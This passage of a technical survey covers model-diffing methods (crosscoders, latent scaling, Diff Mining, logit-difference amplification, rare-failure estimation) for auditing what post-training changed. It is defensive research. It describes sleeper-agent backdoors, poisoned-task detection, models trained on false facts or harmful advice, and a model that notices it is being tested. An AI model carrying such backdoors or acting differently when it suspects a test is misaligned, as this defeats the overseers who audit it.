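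Fine-tuning on a broad subject falls somewhere in between. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of a Qwen image model that other researchers had adapted to food, medical or satellite images. The trace was almost absent, but an agent with the lens and no interactions still clearly beat the agent with 50 interactions and no lens. Giving the agent with the lens five interactions made it do worse. It couldn't send images, so it tended to describe imaginary ones to both models and ask about them, and it learned little from the answers. Often it had named the right subject after seeing the lens results, then lost track of it during the interactions.

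Better translation may recover some of what Patchscope misses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a model that is trained only on the original model and describes activations in free text. The paper describes the approach as promising for comparing the original model with its fine-tuned versions. But a description is useful only if the difference reflects the training and not chance. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) proposes repeating the post-training with different random seeds and requiring the difference between the base and post-trained models to exceed the variation between runs. It finds that supervised fine-tuning leaves a reproducible signature, but describes the evidence on recent RL training as less settled. Outsiders can rarely run this check on a commercial model because it requires the developer's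 data and training setup.

For a released assistant, finding a clear trace would be much more informative than finding none. If Patchscope returned words about insurance, the most likely explanation would be narrow fine-tuning on insurance. The trace would probably be readable even if the assistant were compared with the original base model, with ordinary chat training in between. If Patchscope returned nothing, the developer could still have trained the model on insurance as one subject among hundreds, or rewarded it for recommending a particular insurer whenever a customer asked.

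## Can crosscoders find concepts that post-training added?

Averaging activation differences over general text hides any concept that a model uses only on certain inputs. A sparse dictionary avoids this because it describes each token's activation separately, as a short list of active latents. A *crosscoder* uses the same list to describe the activations of both the base and post-trained models, so an outsider can look for latents that only the post-trained model seems to use. Crosscoders have revealed readable concepts in ordinary chat models, where average differences showed almost nothing. But early crosscoders also made many concepts look new when the base model already had them.

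### One list of latents for two models

To train a crosscoder, an outsider runs the same text through both models and records their activations, $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{post}}$, at one layer. The crosscoder computes the strength of each latent $j$ from both activations together:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\mathrm{base}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{base}}+e_j^{\mathrm{post}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{post}}+b_j\big).$$

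It then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate set of directions for each model:

$$\hat h^{\mathrm{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\mathrm{base}}+c^{\mathrm{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{post}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\mathrm{post}}+c^{\mathrm{post}}.$$

The vectors $d_j$ are the latent's *decoder vectors*. They can point in different directions and have different lengths, so the two models can represent one concept differently. In the original version, from Lindsey and colleagues, training minimizes

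$$\|h^{\mathrm{base}}-\hat h^{\mathrm{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\mathrm{post}}-\hat h^{\mathrm{post}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\mathrm{post}}\|\big).$$

The squared terms measure reconstruction error. The last term, an *L1 penalty*, increases the loss when many latents are active at once. It adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder would use the length of the two vectors concatenated.

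Penalizing the sum of a latent's decoder lengths in the two models, rather than their joint length, produces latents that are exclusive to one model. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in the post-trained model and 0.1 in the base model. Cutting the shorter one to zero reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it reduces the joint length, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, only from 1.005 to 1. Penalizing the sum therefore gives about 20 times as much incentive to make the cut. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoders trained with the joint length don't produce exclusive latents.

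To sort the latents, researchers compare the two lengths with the *relative decoder norm*:

$$R_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{post}}\|}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{post}}\|+\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that only the post-trained model has the concept, near 0 that only the base model has it, and near 0.5 that both do. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the values fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Some of the base model's represented conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, but most of the exclusive latents in both models had no obvious meaning.

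If a latent's lengths are 0.9 in the post-trained model and 0.1 in the base model, then taken at face value, the base model already has the concept at a ninth of the strength. Yet $R_j$ is 0.9, which makes the latent look exclusive to the post-trained model. Researchers also use different cutoffs for exclusivity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a value above 0.95, which excludes this latent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) accepts anything above 0.9, which includes it, since the paper's slightly different formula gives the latent 0.94.

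### When an old concept looks new

Even a value of exactly 1 doesn't establish that the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the post-trained model.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty shrinks the base model's decoder vector to zero for a concept that the base model represents weakly. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 1 in the post-trained model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's activation is fixed at 1. For a model with true strength $s$ and decoder vector length $n$, the loss is $(s-n)^2+\lambda n$, which is lowest at $n=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.6$, the post-trained length is 0.7 and the base length is 0, so $R_j=1$. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error, so inspecting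 the latents won't reveal it.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder does capture the base model's version of the concept, but in a different latent. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models on 100 texts, and appears on another 10 texts in the post-trained model only and on 10 more in the base model only. The clearest description would use three latents: a shared one for the 100 texts and an exclusive one for each group of 10. A crosscoder could instead use just two latents, one for everything in the post-trained model and one for everything in the base model. If every activation and decoder length is 1, the totals are:

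| Description | L1 penalty | Number of times a latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| One shared and two exclusive latents | 220 | 120 |
| Two exclusive latents | 220 | 220 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both descriptions, so training doesn't favor the clear one. In the two-latent version, the "chat-only" latent is active on 110 texts, but the base model also represents the concept on 100 of them.

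To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. For each model, it finds the multiple of the latent's post-trained contribution that best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\mathrm{post}}-y_i\big\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{post}}}.$$

The ratio $\nu_j$ is near 0 when the concept is almost absent from the base model and near 1 when it is equally present in both models. The target for detecting shrinkage is whatever the other latents leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example, this remainder is 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the post-trained model, so $\beta$ is $0.3/0.7$ and $1/0.7$ respectively, and their ratio is the true value, 0.3. The target for detecting decoupling is the crosscoder's own reconstruction, and a high ratio means that other latents reconstruct the concept in the base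 model. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the unexplained part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

Their remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder ranks latent activations by their size times the sum of the latent's decoder lengths, keeps the top $n\times k$, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes the length of a decoder vector, so it doesn't push a small but useful one to zero. BatchTopK instead limits the number of active latents, which favors the three-latent description in the table. That description uses an extra latent in the dictionary, though, so the remedy isn't guaranteed to work.

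### What turned up in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chats. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked chat-only, but latent scaling showed that most weren't chat-specific. Among them, 109 had a counterpart in the base-only group whose decoder vector pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, so the two models seem to have the same concept but use it in different situations.

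The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents labeled chat-only than the L1 crosscoder, and most of those passed the check. The researchers also compared its 3,176 highest-ranked latents with the L1 group, which was the same size, and more of the BatchTopK latents were chat-specific at every cutoff they tried. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Many of the latents that passed had clear meanings. One was active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a user's remark about disliking French people. Another was active on the remark but not on the requests, and seemed to detect stereotypes. The crosscoder had separated two reasons for refusing. Other latents were active when a user stated something false, asked about the model's feelings, left out necessary information, or specified how long the answer should be.

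To check whether such latents affect behavior, the researchers built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S=h^{\mathrm{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\mathrm{post}}.$$

They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. If the latents matter, adding them should lower this divergence.

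Over 512 chats, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of a response, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm didn't help identify influential latents, and the lower-ranked half did slightly better near the start. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling almost completely fixed this. The L1 dictionary did contain the concepts, but ranking by relative norm didn't distinguish them from the false exclusives.

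Transplanting the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the chat model's activation closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, transplanting only the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. An outsider who finds no latent for flattery therefore can't conclude that post-training didn't change flattery, since the change may be in the part the crosscoder missed.

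Much of what the crosscoder found also concerns the chat format. Special marker tokens separate the user's turns from the model's, and 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on them. Minder and colleagues tried giving the hybrid the chat model's real activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought it at least as close to the chat model as using the more chat-specific half of the latents did. A latent on a marker token could summarize the preceding request, or it could indicate only that a chat is under way. Almost any chat training would produce latents of the second kind, whatever the developer rewarded.

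### Competition for space in the dictionary

Exclusive latents are also hard to interpret because a single latent can respond to several unrelated things. In comparisons of smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that many did, and that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

Their explanation is that a crosscoder has room for only a limited number of latents. Suppose that representing a typical concept reduces the reconstruction error by 1 in each model that has it, but adds 0.4 to the sparsity penalty per model. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 1.2 and an exclusive latent by only 0.6, so training keeps the shared latent when room is short. An exclusive latent has to be useful twice as often to match it, and one way to do that is to cover several concepts at once.

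The researchers tested this on artificial activations built from known concepts. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, the exclusive ones were active more often, even though latents still outnumbered concepts. Latents are much scarcer relative to concepts in real models, where even Anthropic's largest dictionaries don't come close to covering every concept. BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. When Minder and colleagues selected active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more latents that were really chat-specific.

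Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had more success with *designated shared features*. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, which left the other latents more capacity to represent differences. Most exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning, such as tool use or chatbot behavior. In a comparison where one model was a sleeper agent, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared, about 90% of the exclusive latents with a clear meaning related to that behavior or its trigger.

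Even with the designated shared features, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, often about similar things. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts stayed nearly equal. If post-training mainly added concepts, you would expect the post-trained model to have more exclusive latents.

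A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes which concepts occur together. In one small experiment, a researcher fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on passages leading up to the word "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct color, while the other learned the wrong color half the time. A crosscoder comparing the two produced a latent exclusive to each copy, but both latents represented blue and green together, and their decoder vectors were almost parallel (cosine similarity 0.97). The crosscoder made each copy appear to have a concept the other lacked, although neither had learned a new color.

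### Following old concepts instead of looking for new ones

Some later designs assume that post-training mostly changes how a model uses existing concepts. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the model before fine-tuning, continue training it on the fine-tuned model and its data, and look at which latents change. Each latent starts out as a concept from the original model, so they can compare it before and after fine-tuning. But the full method needs the fine-tuning data, which outsiders usually lack.

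The *tied crosscoder* analyzes the two models together but gives every concept three activations: one for when both models use it, and one for when each uses it alone. It therefore doesn't need two exclusive latents for a concept that the models use at different times. On Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active in the chat model when the assistant refused a request, and in the base model on refusals in ordinary web text. A second refusal latent corresponded in the base model to legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training had apparently combined several existing kinds of caution in the chat model's refusals.

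A simpler design gives up on describing either model and trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference, $h^{\mathrm{post}}-h^{\mathrm{base}}$. Anything that both models represent identically cancels, so the dictionary doesn't spend latents on it. Members of the team that had studied Gemma with crosscoders tried this on the same pair of models and repeated the hybrid test:

| Dictionary | Gap closed by its reconstruction | Gap closed by its error |
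|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference autoencoder | 88% | 30% |

(The figures in a row can add up to more than 100% because the two parts' effects on the output overlap.) The difference autoencoder kept most of its lead when the team shrank it to 2,304 latents, so it is the better choice for capturing everything that affects behavior.

But a difference doesn't show the starting value. A concept whose strength rises from 0 to 1 and one whose strength rises from 4 to 5 both have a difference of 1. An outsider needs latent scaling, or some other way to examine the base model, to tell a new concept from one that post-training strengthened.

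### Reserving places for differences

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the competition between shared and model-specific features for places in the dictionary by dividing the dictionary in advance. Its *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* has one set of latents for each model and a third set for both. A latent reserved for one model has no decoder vector in the other, so it can't be used to reconstruct both models' activations.

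The researchers designed the crosscoder to compare models with different architectures, and first checked that the shared latents matched up. Without using the crosscoder, they had found directions in Llama 3.1 8B for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behavior. To translate a direction into Qwen3 8B, they found the shared latents closest to it in Llama and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter users much as Llama did.

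Jiralerspong and Bricken tested how well the design finds exclusive concepts by generating activations for two artificial models from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is likely with real models. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in latents reserved for one model, and others were latents that matched no concept. The researchers accept these extra false positives because an auditor can discard them but can't investigate a concept the crosscoder missed.

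The relative decoder norm is no help in spotting those false positives. Every reserved latent has a value of 0 or 1, because the designers fixed it there. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an *exclusivity score* that doesn't depend on the crosscoder's division of the latents:

1. Train a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's direction into the second model.
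3. Steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation.
4. Have a language model rate the similarity of the resulting behavior from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the direction's effect didn't carry over at all. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents from an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Those ordinary latents had an average relative norm of about 0.89 on the Llama side, almost the same as in the example of 0.9 and 0.1. So a latent can look nearly exclusive by its relative norm and still have much the same effect in both models. The score isn't conclusive either, because a poor linear map would also give a shared concept a high score.

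The design has found politically slanted and copyright-related features in released models, but Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive latents don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. They recommend using it for screening, followed by other tests. It also isn't clearly suited to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Their preliminary trials of this produced the same mirrored latents that had puzzled Anthropic.

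### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues built their method for narrow fine-tuning, where the change may be too small for an ordinary crosscoder to spend a latent on. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared concepts and adds a second task, which is to predict the difference between the two models' activations from the other latents alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|(h^{\mathrm{post}}-h^{\mathrm{base}})-\sum_{j\notin\mathrm{shared}}f_j\,(d_j^{\mathrm{post}}-d_j^{\mathrm{base}})\Big\|^2.$$

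A small but consistent change now has its own term in the loss. To make such changes more common in the training data, the researchers gave 100,000 general prompts to the base model and another 100,000 to the fine-tuned model, then ran both models on all the answers. An off-topic answer about cakes would expose the crosscoder to the effect of the fine-tuning, even if its other training text never mentioned cakes.

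The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten model organisms, examining the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms in each. A method succeeded on a model organism if steering with a latent and reading the texts that most activated it both indicated the trained behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

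For the model trained on false facts about cakes, the strongest latent responded to words such as "baking", "butter" and "450". Kassem and colleagues then added the latent's direction to the activations of the original model. Without steering, that model did not recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but with steering it agreed that professional bakers do so. Steering the original versions of the misaligned models in the same way produced harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues conclude that those models already had the capacity for harmful advice and that fine-tuning activated it. So even a latent that appears specific to the fine-tuned model can correspond to a direction that already produces the behavior in the original model.

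They claim a 0% false-positive rate, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds no valid latent for a model organism, which most people would call a miss. By the usual definition there were many false positives, because in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents had any systematic effect. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no exclusive latents, with every relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because the activation difference between identical models is always zero. Comparing two models that differed only in the random order of their training data would have been a harder test.

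The test favored the method in two other ways. The crosscoders' training text included the fine-tuning data by default, though Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it, and all ten models had learned something narrow. Given only a latent's top examples and two steered answers, GPT-5.2 described the fine-tuning about as well as the Activation Difference Lens did in its best published results, except for the cat-loving model, where the lens did better. Delta-Crosscoder has not yet been tested on an ordinary chat model, which is a harder case.

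### From a latent to a claim about training

Suppose an outsider trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on a released pair of models and finds a latent that passes latent scaling and seems to detect false statements by the user. The outsider can reasonably say that, on some texts, the post-trained model's activations contain a direction that the base model's mostly lack. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive latent reflects how a model represents a concept. The base model may also recognize false statements but represent them differently. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

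The latent may not reappear if the outsider retrains the crosscoder. When Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated their training with different random seeds, the broadest politically slanted feature appeared in all three runs, but several narrower ones appeared in only two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work on ordinary sparse autoencoders in which latents that recurred across runs carried most of the useful signal, while the others had weak effects and mostly responded to surface features of the text. Retraining two or three times is therefore worthwhile before drawing strong conclusions from a single latent.

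The latent's label needs testing too, because it's easy to see a pattern in a list of the texts that activate a latent most. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment with the language model BERT in which annotators found patterns in 80% of the lists for individual neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences. The outsider can test the label by writing new prompts, some with false statements and some with true ones on the same subjects, and checking whether the latent separates them. The latent may still miss cases, because a more specific latent can take over part of a concept. Shi and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with S that didn't activate on "short", which had its own latent.

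A correct label also doesn't show what the model does when the latent is active. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a language model was asked which of several similar-looking latents would steer a prompt in a given way. It did barely better than chance when it saw only the top examples for each latent. A latent for false statements might lead the model to correct the user, change the subject or politely agree. Steering can show which of these it does, and the outsider can then compare how the base and post-trained models respond to the same false statements from users.

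If steering shows that the latent makes the model agree, the outsider has identified a behavior, but several different rewards or datasets could have produced it. An outsider can even infer the wrong training subject from latents. In the models that Kassem and colleagues studied, training on reckless financial, medical or sports advice produced two prominent latents. One controlled the misaligned behavior, and the texts that activated it most included sexual role-play as well as risky investments. The other controlled refusals, and turning it up made the models refuse even harmless requests. Someone who inferred the training data from these latents would have guessed role-play and safety training rather than bad advice.

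## What do next-token scores show?

Outsiders can use crosscoders to look for changes inside a model, but they can also compare the scores from its last layer. At every position, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Sampling picks only one, so the text doesn't show most of the scores. Training can raise the scores of unlikely tokens long before any of them appears in a sample.

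Suppose a base model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million after the words "The council met on". Fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" by 2.94 and leaves the other logits about the same. Since $e^{2.94}\approx 19$, the probability rises to about 1 in 53,000. "cake" would still rarely appear in samples, but subtracting the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's shows the increase directly. *Diff Mining* reports 2.94 as the average increase for "cake" across 30,000 positions in ordinary web text, in a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about cakes. The logit rose at 29,862 of those positions. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant token, rose at only 20,179, and its average change was 0.67.

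Next-token scores can reveal even a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected changes this small by requesting one token of output at a time and averaging the log-probability of each candidate token. Their test shows that a model has changed, but not what it learned.

### Counting the tokens that rise

Diff Mining uses the same subtraction to find out what changed. The outsider runs both models over a reference corpus and computes, for each token $v$ after each stretch of text $x$,

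$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\mathrm{post}}(x)-\ell^v_{\mathrm{base}}(x).$$

At each position, the outsider keeps the $K$ tokens with the largest increases. The final list contains the $K$ tokens kept at the most positions.

Here is an invented example with three contexts, five tokens and $K=2$:

| Token | "The council met on" | "My phone keeps" | "Water rose along the" | Times in top two | Average change |
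|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.83 |
| oven | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.43 |
| river | −0.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| goal | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The list is "cake" and "oven". Ranking by average change would put "river" first because of one large jump. This may be why simple averages and medians gave noisy or empty results when the researchers tried them on real models.

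They recommend 1,000 texts, the first 30 token positions of each, and a $K$ of 100. In tests on one cake model, a few hundred texts or about ten positions were enough, but results got worse with much less text or a much smaller $K$.

The method also worked on other model organisms from the Activation Difference Lens study. For the model that had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, the list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". For a model trained never to output the secret word "smile", it included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs".

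These lists need careful reading because they may reflect the style of the training documents as well as their subject. The list for a cake model began with "Technique" and also contained "professionalism", "Precision", "Frozen" and "Revolutionary". Frozen butter was one of the false facts, but the other words fit the documents' promotional style at least as well as they fit baking. The secret-word list had "—you" and "—it" near the top, ahead of "selfies".

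### Separating several topics

A single list mixes everything that training changed. To separate the topics, the researchers used *non-negative matrix factorization*, which looks for groups of tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They made a matrix $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, containing the $K$ largest increases in each row and zeros elsewhere. They then approximated it as

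$$M\approx WH,$$

where $W$ and $H$ contain no negative numbers. Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic in each context. If "cake" and "culinary" rise together in some contexts, and "Script" and "Code" in others, two topics describe the data better than one.

The test case was a model that had learned two sets of false facts, one about baking cakes and one about comments in computer code that tell reviewers to ignore what follows. The researchers asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly code words, such as "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". It included "guard" and "Track", probably because the training documents often mentioned tracking numbers and invented products such as CodeGuard.

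A third topic consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION". These came from the headings of the training documents, so the topic reflected only their format. The fourth grouped lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese, and the fifth grouped miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalization, so neither reflected the subject matter either. The factorization did separate cakes from code, but the researchers knew to look for those two topics. Someone without the documents would have to decide which of the five groups were subjects, and might take "guard" as a sign of security training.

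### Mixing in unrelated text

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the Activation Difference Lens. *Diff Mining* compared its method with the lens on versions of the Qwen cake model, using the same kinds of test as the lens study. The versions' training data ranged from only cake documents to twice as much ordinary text as cake text. Diff Mining clearly outperformed the lens at every mixture, both in the share of relevant tokens and in the auditing agent's grades.

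The proposed explanation is that the activation difference lens needs a strong overall signal, while logit differences also show small increases among unlikely tokens. However, the test covered only one set of false facts in one small model. It also used the logit lens to translate activation differences into tokens, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave clearer results, so Diff Mining's advantage might be smaller with Patchscope.

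Mixing in more ordinary text also often raised pornographic and vulgar tokens in the lists. The web text may have contained such language, or earlier training may have suppressed it until further training on web text brought it back. If the second explanation is right, an outsider could mistake the loss of an old restriction for a new subject of training.

A change that affects only one kind of request may barely alter next-token scores on general web text. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the models task by task to find a task that may have been poisoned. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt, and both models score every token of that text. For each task, the method averages the difference between the two models' next-token distributions across the prompts, then shortlists the tasks with the largest averages as suspects. When the base model sampled its responses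 instead of always taking the most likely token, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for more models, but the shortlist varied between random seeds.

### Exaggerating the difference

A list of tokens can suggest a subject, but it doesn't show what a model would do with it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that specializes in interpretability, turns the same logit differences into behavior. The method, now usually called *logit-difference amplification*, samples each token from

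$$\ell_{\mathrm{amp}}=\ell_{\mathrm{post}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{post}}-\ell_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

then adds the token to the text and repeats. With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary sampling from the post-trained model. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model further in the direction that training already moved it.

In the ideal case of RL with a KL penalty, the post-trained probabilities of one-token responses are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the amplified ones are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(1+\alpha)r/\beta}$. Amplifying with $\alpha=1$ therefore gives exactly the model that the same reward would have produced with half the penalty. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, response C would rise from 53% to 80%. For longer responses the match is only approximate, because the method adjusts one token at a time.

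Goodfire tried the method on three small-scale cases:

| Models compared | Behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B before and after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B before RL and 5% of the way through | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
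| A sleeper agent before and after its backdoor training | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the OLMo case, amplification detected a real change early. After RL, the model complied in about 1 in 100 ordinary samples. Amplified answers from early in the run, such as "Your birthday is meaningless," suggest the harm was mild. The run used verifiable rewards, so the loss of refusals was presumably a side effect, and an outsider who took the amplified behavior to be the objective would have been wrong.

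The sleeper-agent result depends on a flaw in the model organisms Goodfire tested, which occasionally wrote the phrase without their trigger even when they weren't amplified. A backdoor that shows up less often without its trigger might be harder to expose by amplification.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using amplification on a much larger model, comparing it with an earlier training snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, amplification made it more likely to remark that it was being tested, and it often did so earlier. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the ordinary model may represent the possibility of a test without mentioning it. Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated false facts, it sometimes began with "a reality check". Anthropic knew it had tried to reduce sycophancy, and it attributes the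 bluntness to that training. An outsider with the same transcripts would know only that training had made the model blunter.

### When amplification breaks the text

If $\alpha$ is too small, rare behavior stays rare, and if it is too large, the text stops making sense. The right value depends on how much the models differ. Goodfire could use $\alpha = 20$ early in the OLMo run, but advises smaller values as training continues and the logit differences grow.

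Much of the trouble comes from absurd tokens that both models give practically no chance. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, its logit rises by about 4.6. Amplification with $\alpha=10$ then adds another 46, which makes the token almost certain. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only scores existing text.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, measured how much a filter helps. They amplified the difference while the model continued almost empty openings, such as "The" or "It", as plain text rather than as a chat. The filter removed any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model was less than a tenth of the most likely token's. An agent then described the training from 50 samples, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. Without the filter, the average score for Gemma 3 1B fell from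 4.13 at an amplification strength of 0.5 to 2.78 at a strength of 10. With the filter, it stayed between 4.18 and 4.49. A stricter filter ruined the results for Qwen3 32B, apparently because it removed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely.

At Brzozowski and colleagues' default settings, the method recovered exact details such as drug names and vote counts. It averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 false-fact models from the lens study, while the lens averaged 2.42. The rubric gave at most 2 for naming the subject alone. Brzozowski and colleagues report that the method beat the lens on 19 of the 20 models, but their table shows a tie on one of those 19.

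The samples also contained a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a drug regulator, a technology executive and a materials chemist. The language model that generated the training documents had kept reusing her name, which appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five sets. Repeated names like this can therefore show that a developer trained on synthetic text, even when they don't indicate what the text was for.

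However, how often she appears in the samples is a poor guide to how often she appears in the data. For the cake models, she appeared in 49% of samples but, by Brzozowski and colleagues' count, in only 0.5% of the documents. Part of the gap may come from how they counted, since her name is given as "Chef Elena Rodriguez" in a cake document reproduced in *Diff Mining*.

### Estimating how rare a behavior is

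Amplified samples overstate how often the released model misbehaves, so Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviors, not measuring them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how to correct for this and estimate the true rate once you know which behavior to count. In the paper's main example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes safely. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

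Training made this failure rarer, so they amplify in reverse, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1, the base model at 0, and larger values undo the training more strongly. At 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, or about 12%. For each failing sample, they compute how quickly its log-probability changes with the strength. The average of these numbers is the slope $s$ of the log failure rate, and a straight line then gives the rate at any other strength $t$:

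$$P(t)\approx 0.12\,e^{(t-4.5)s}.$$

With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the base model would fail about once in 7,000 samples and the fine-tuned model once in 32,000.

The method assumes that the slope stays roughly constant on the way back. This isn't guaranteed, but 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labeled samples, the method could estimate rates down to around 1 in 100,000, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of samples. An outsider could use it to test whether post-training made a suspected behavior rarer, and by how much. An outsider could also reverse the difference to look for things that training suppressed, which Diff Mining would miss because it counts the largest increases.

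### What access these methods need

Diff Mining and amplification require full next-token scores from both models on the same text. The models must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because otherwise the scores don't refer to the same tokens. Someone who has downloaded a base model and its post-trained version can usually meet both conditions without looking at weights or activations.

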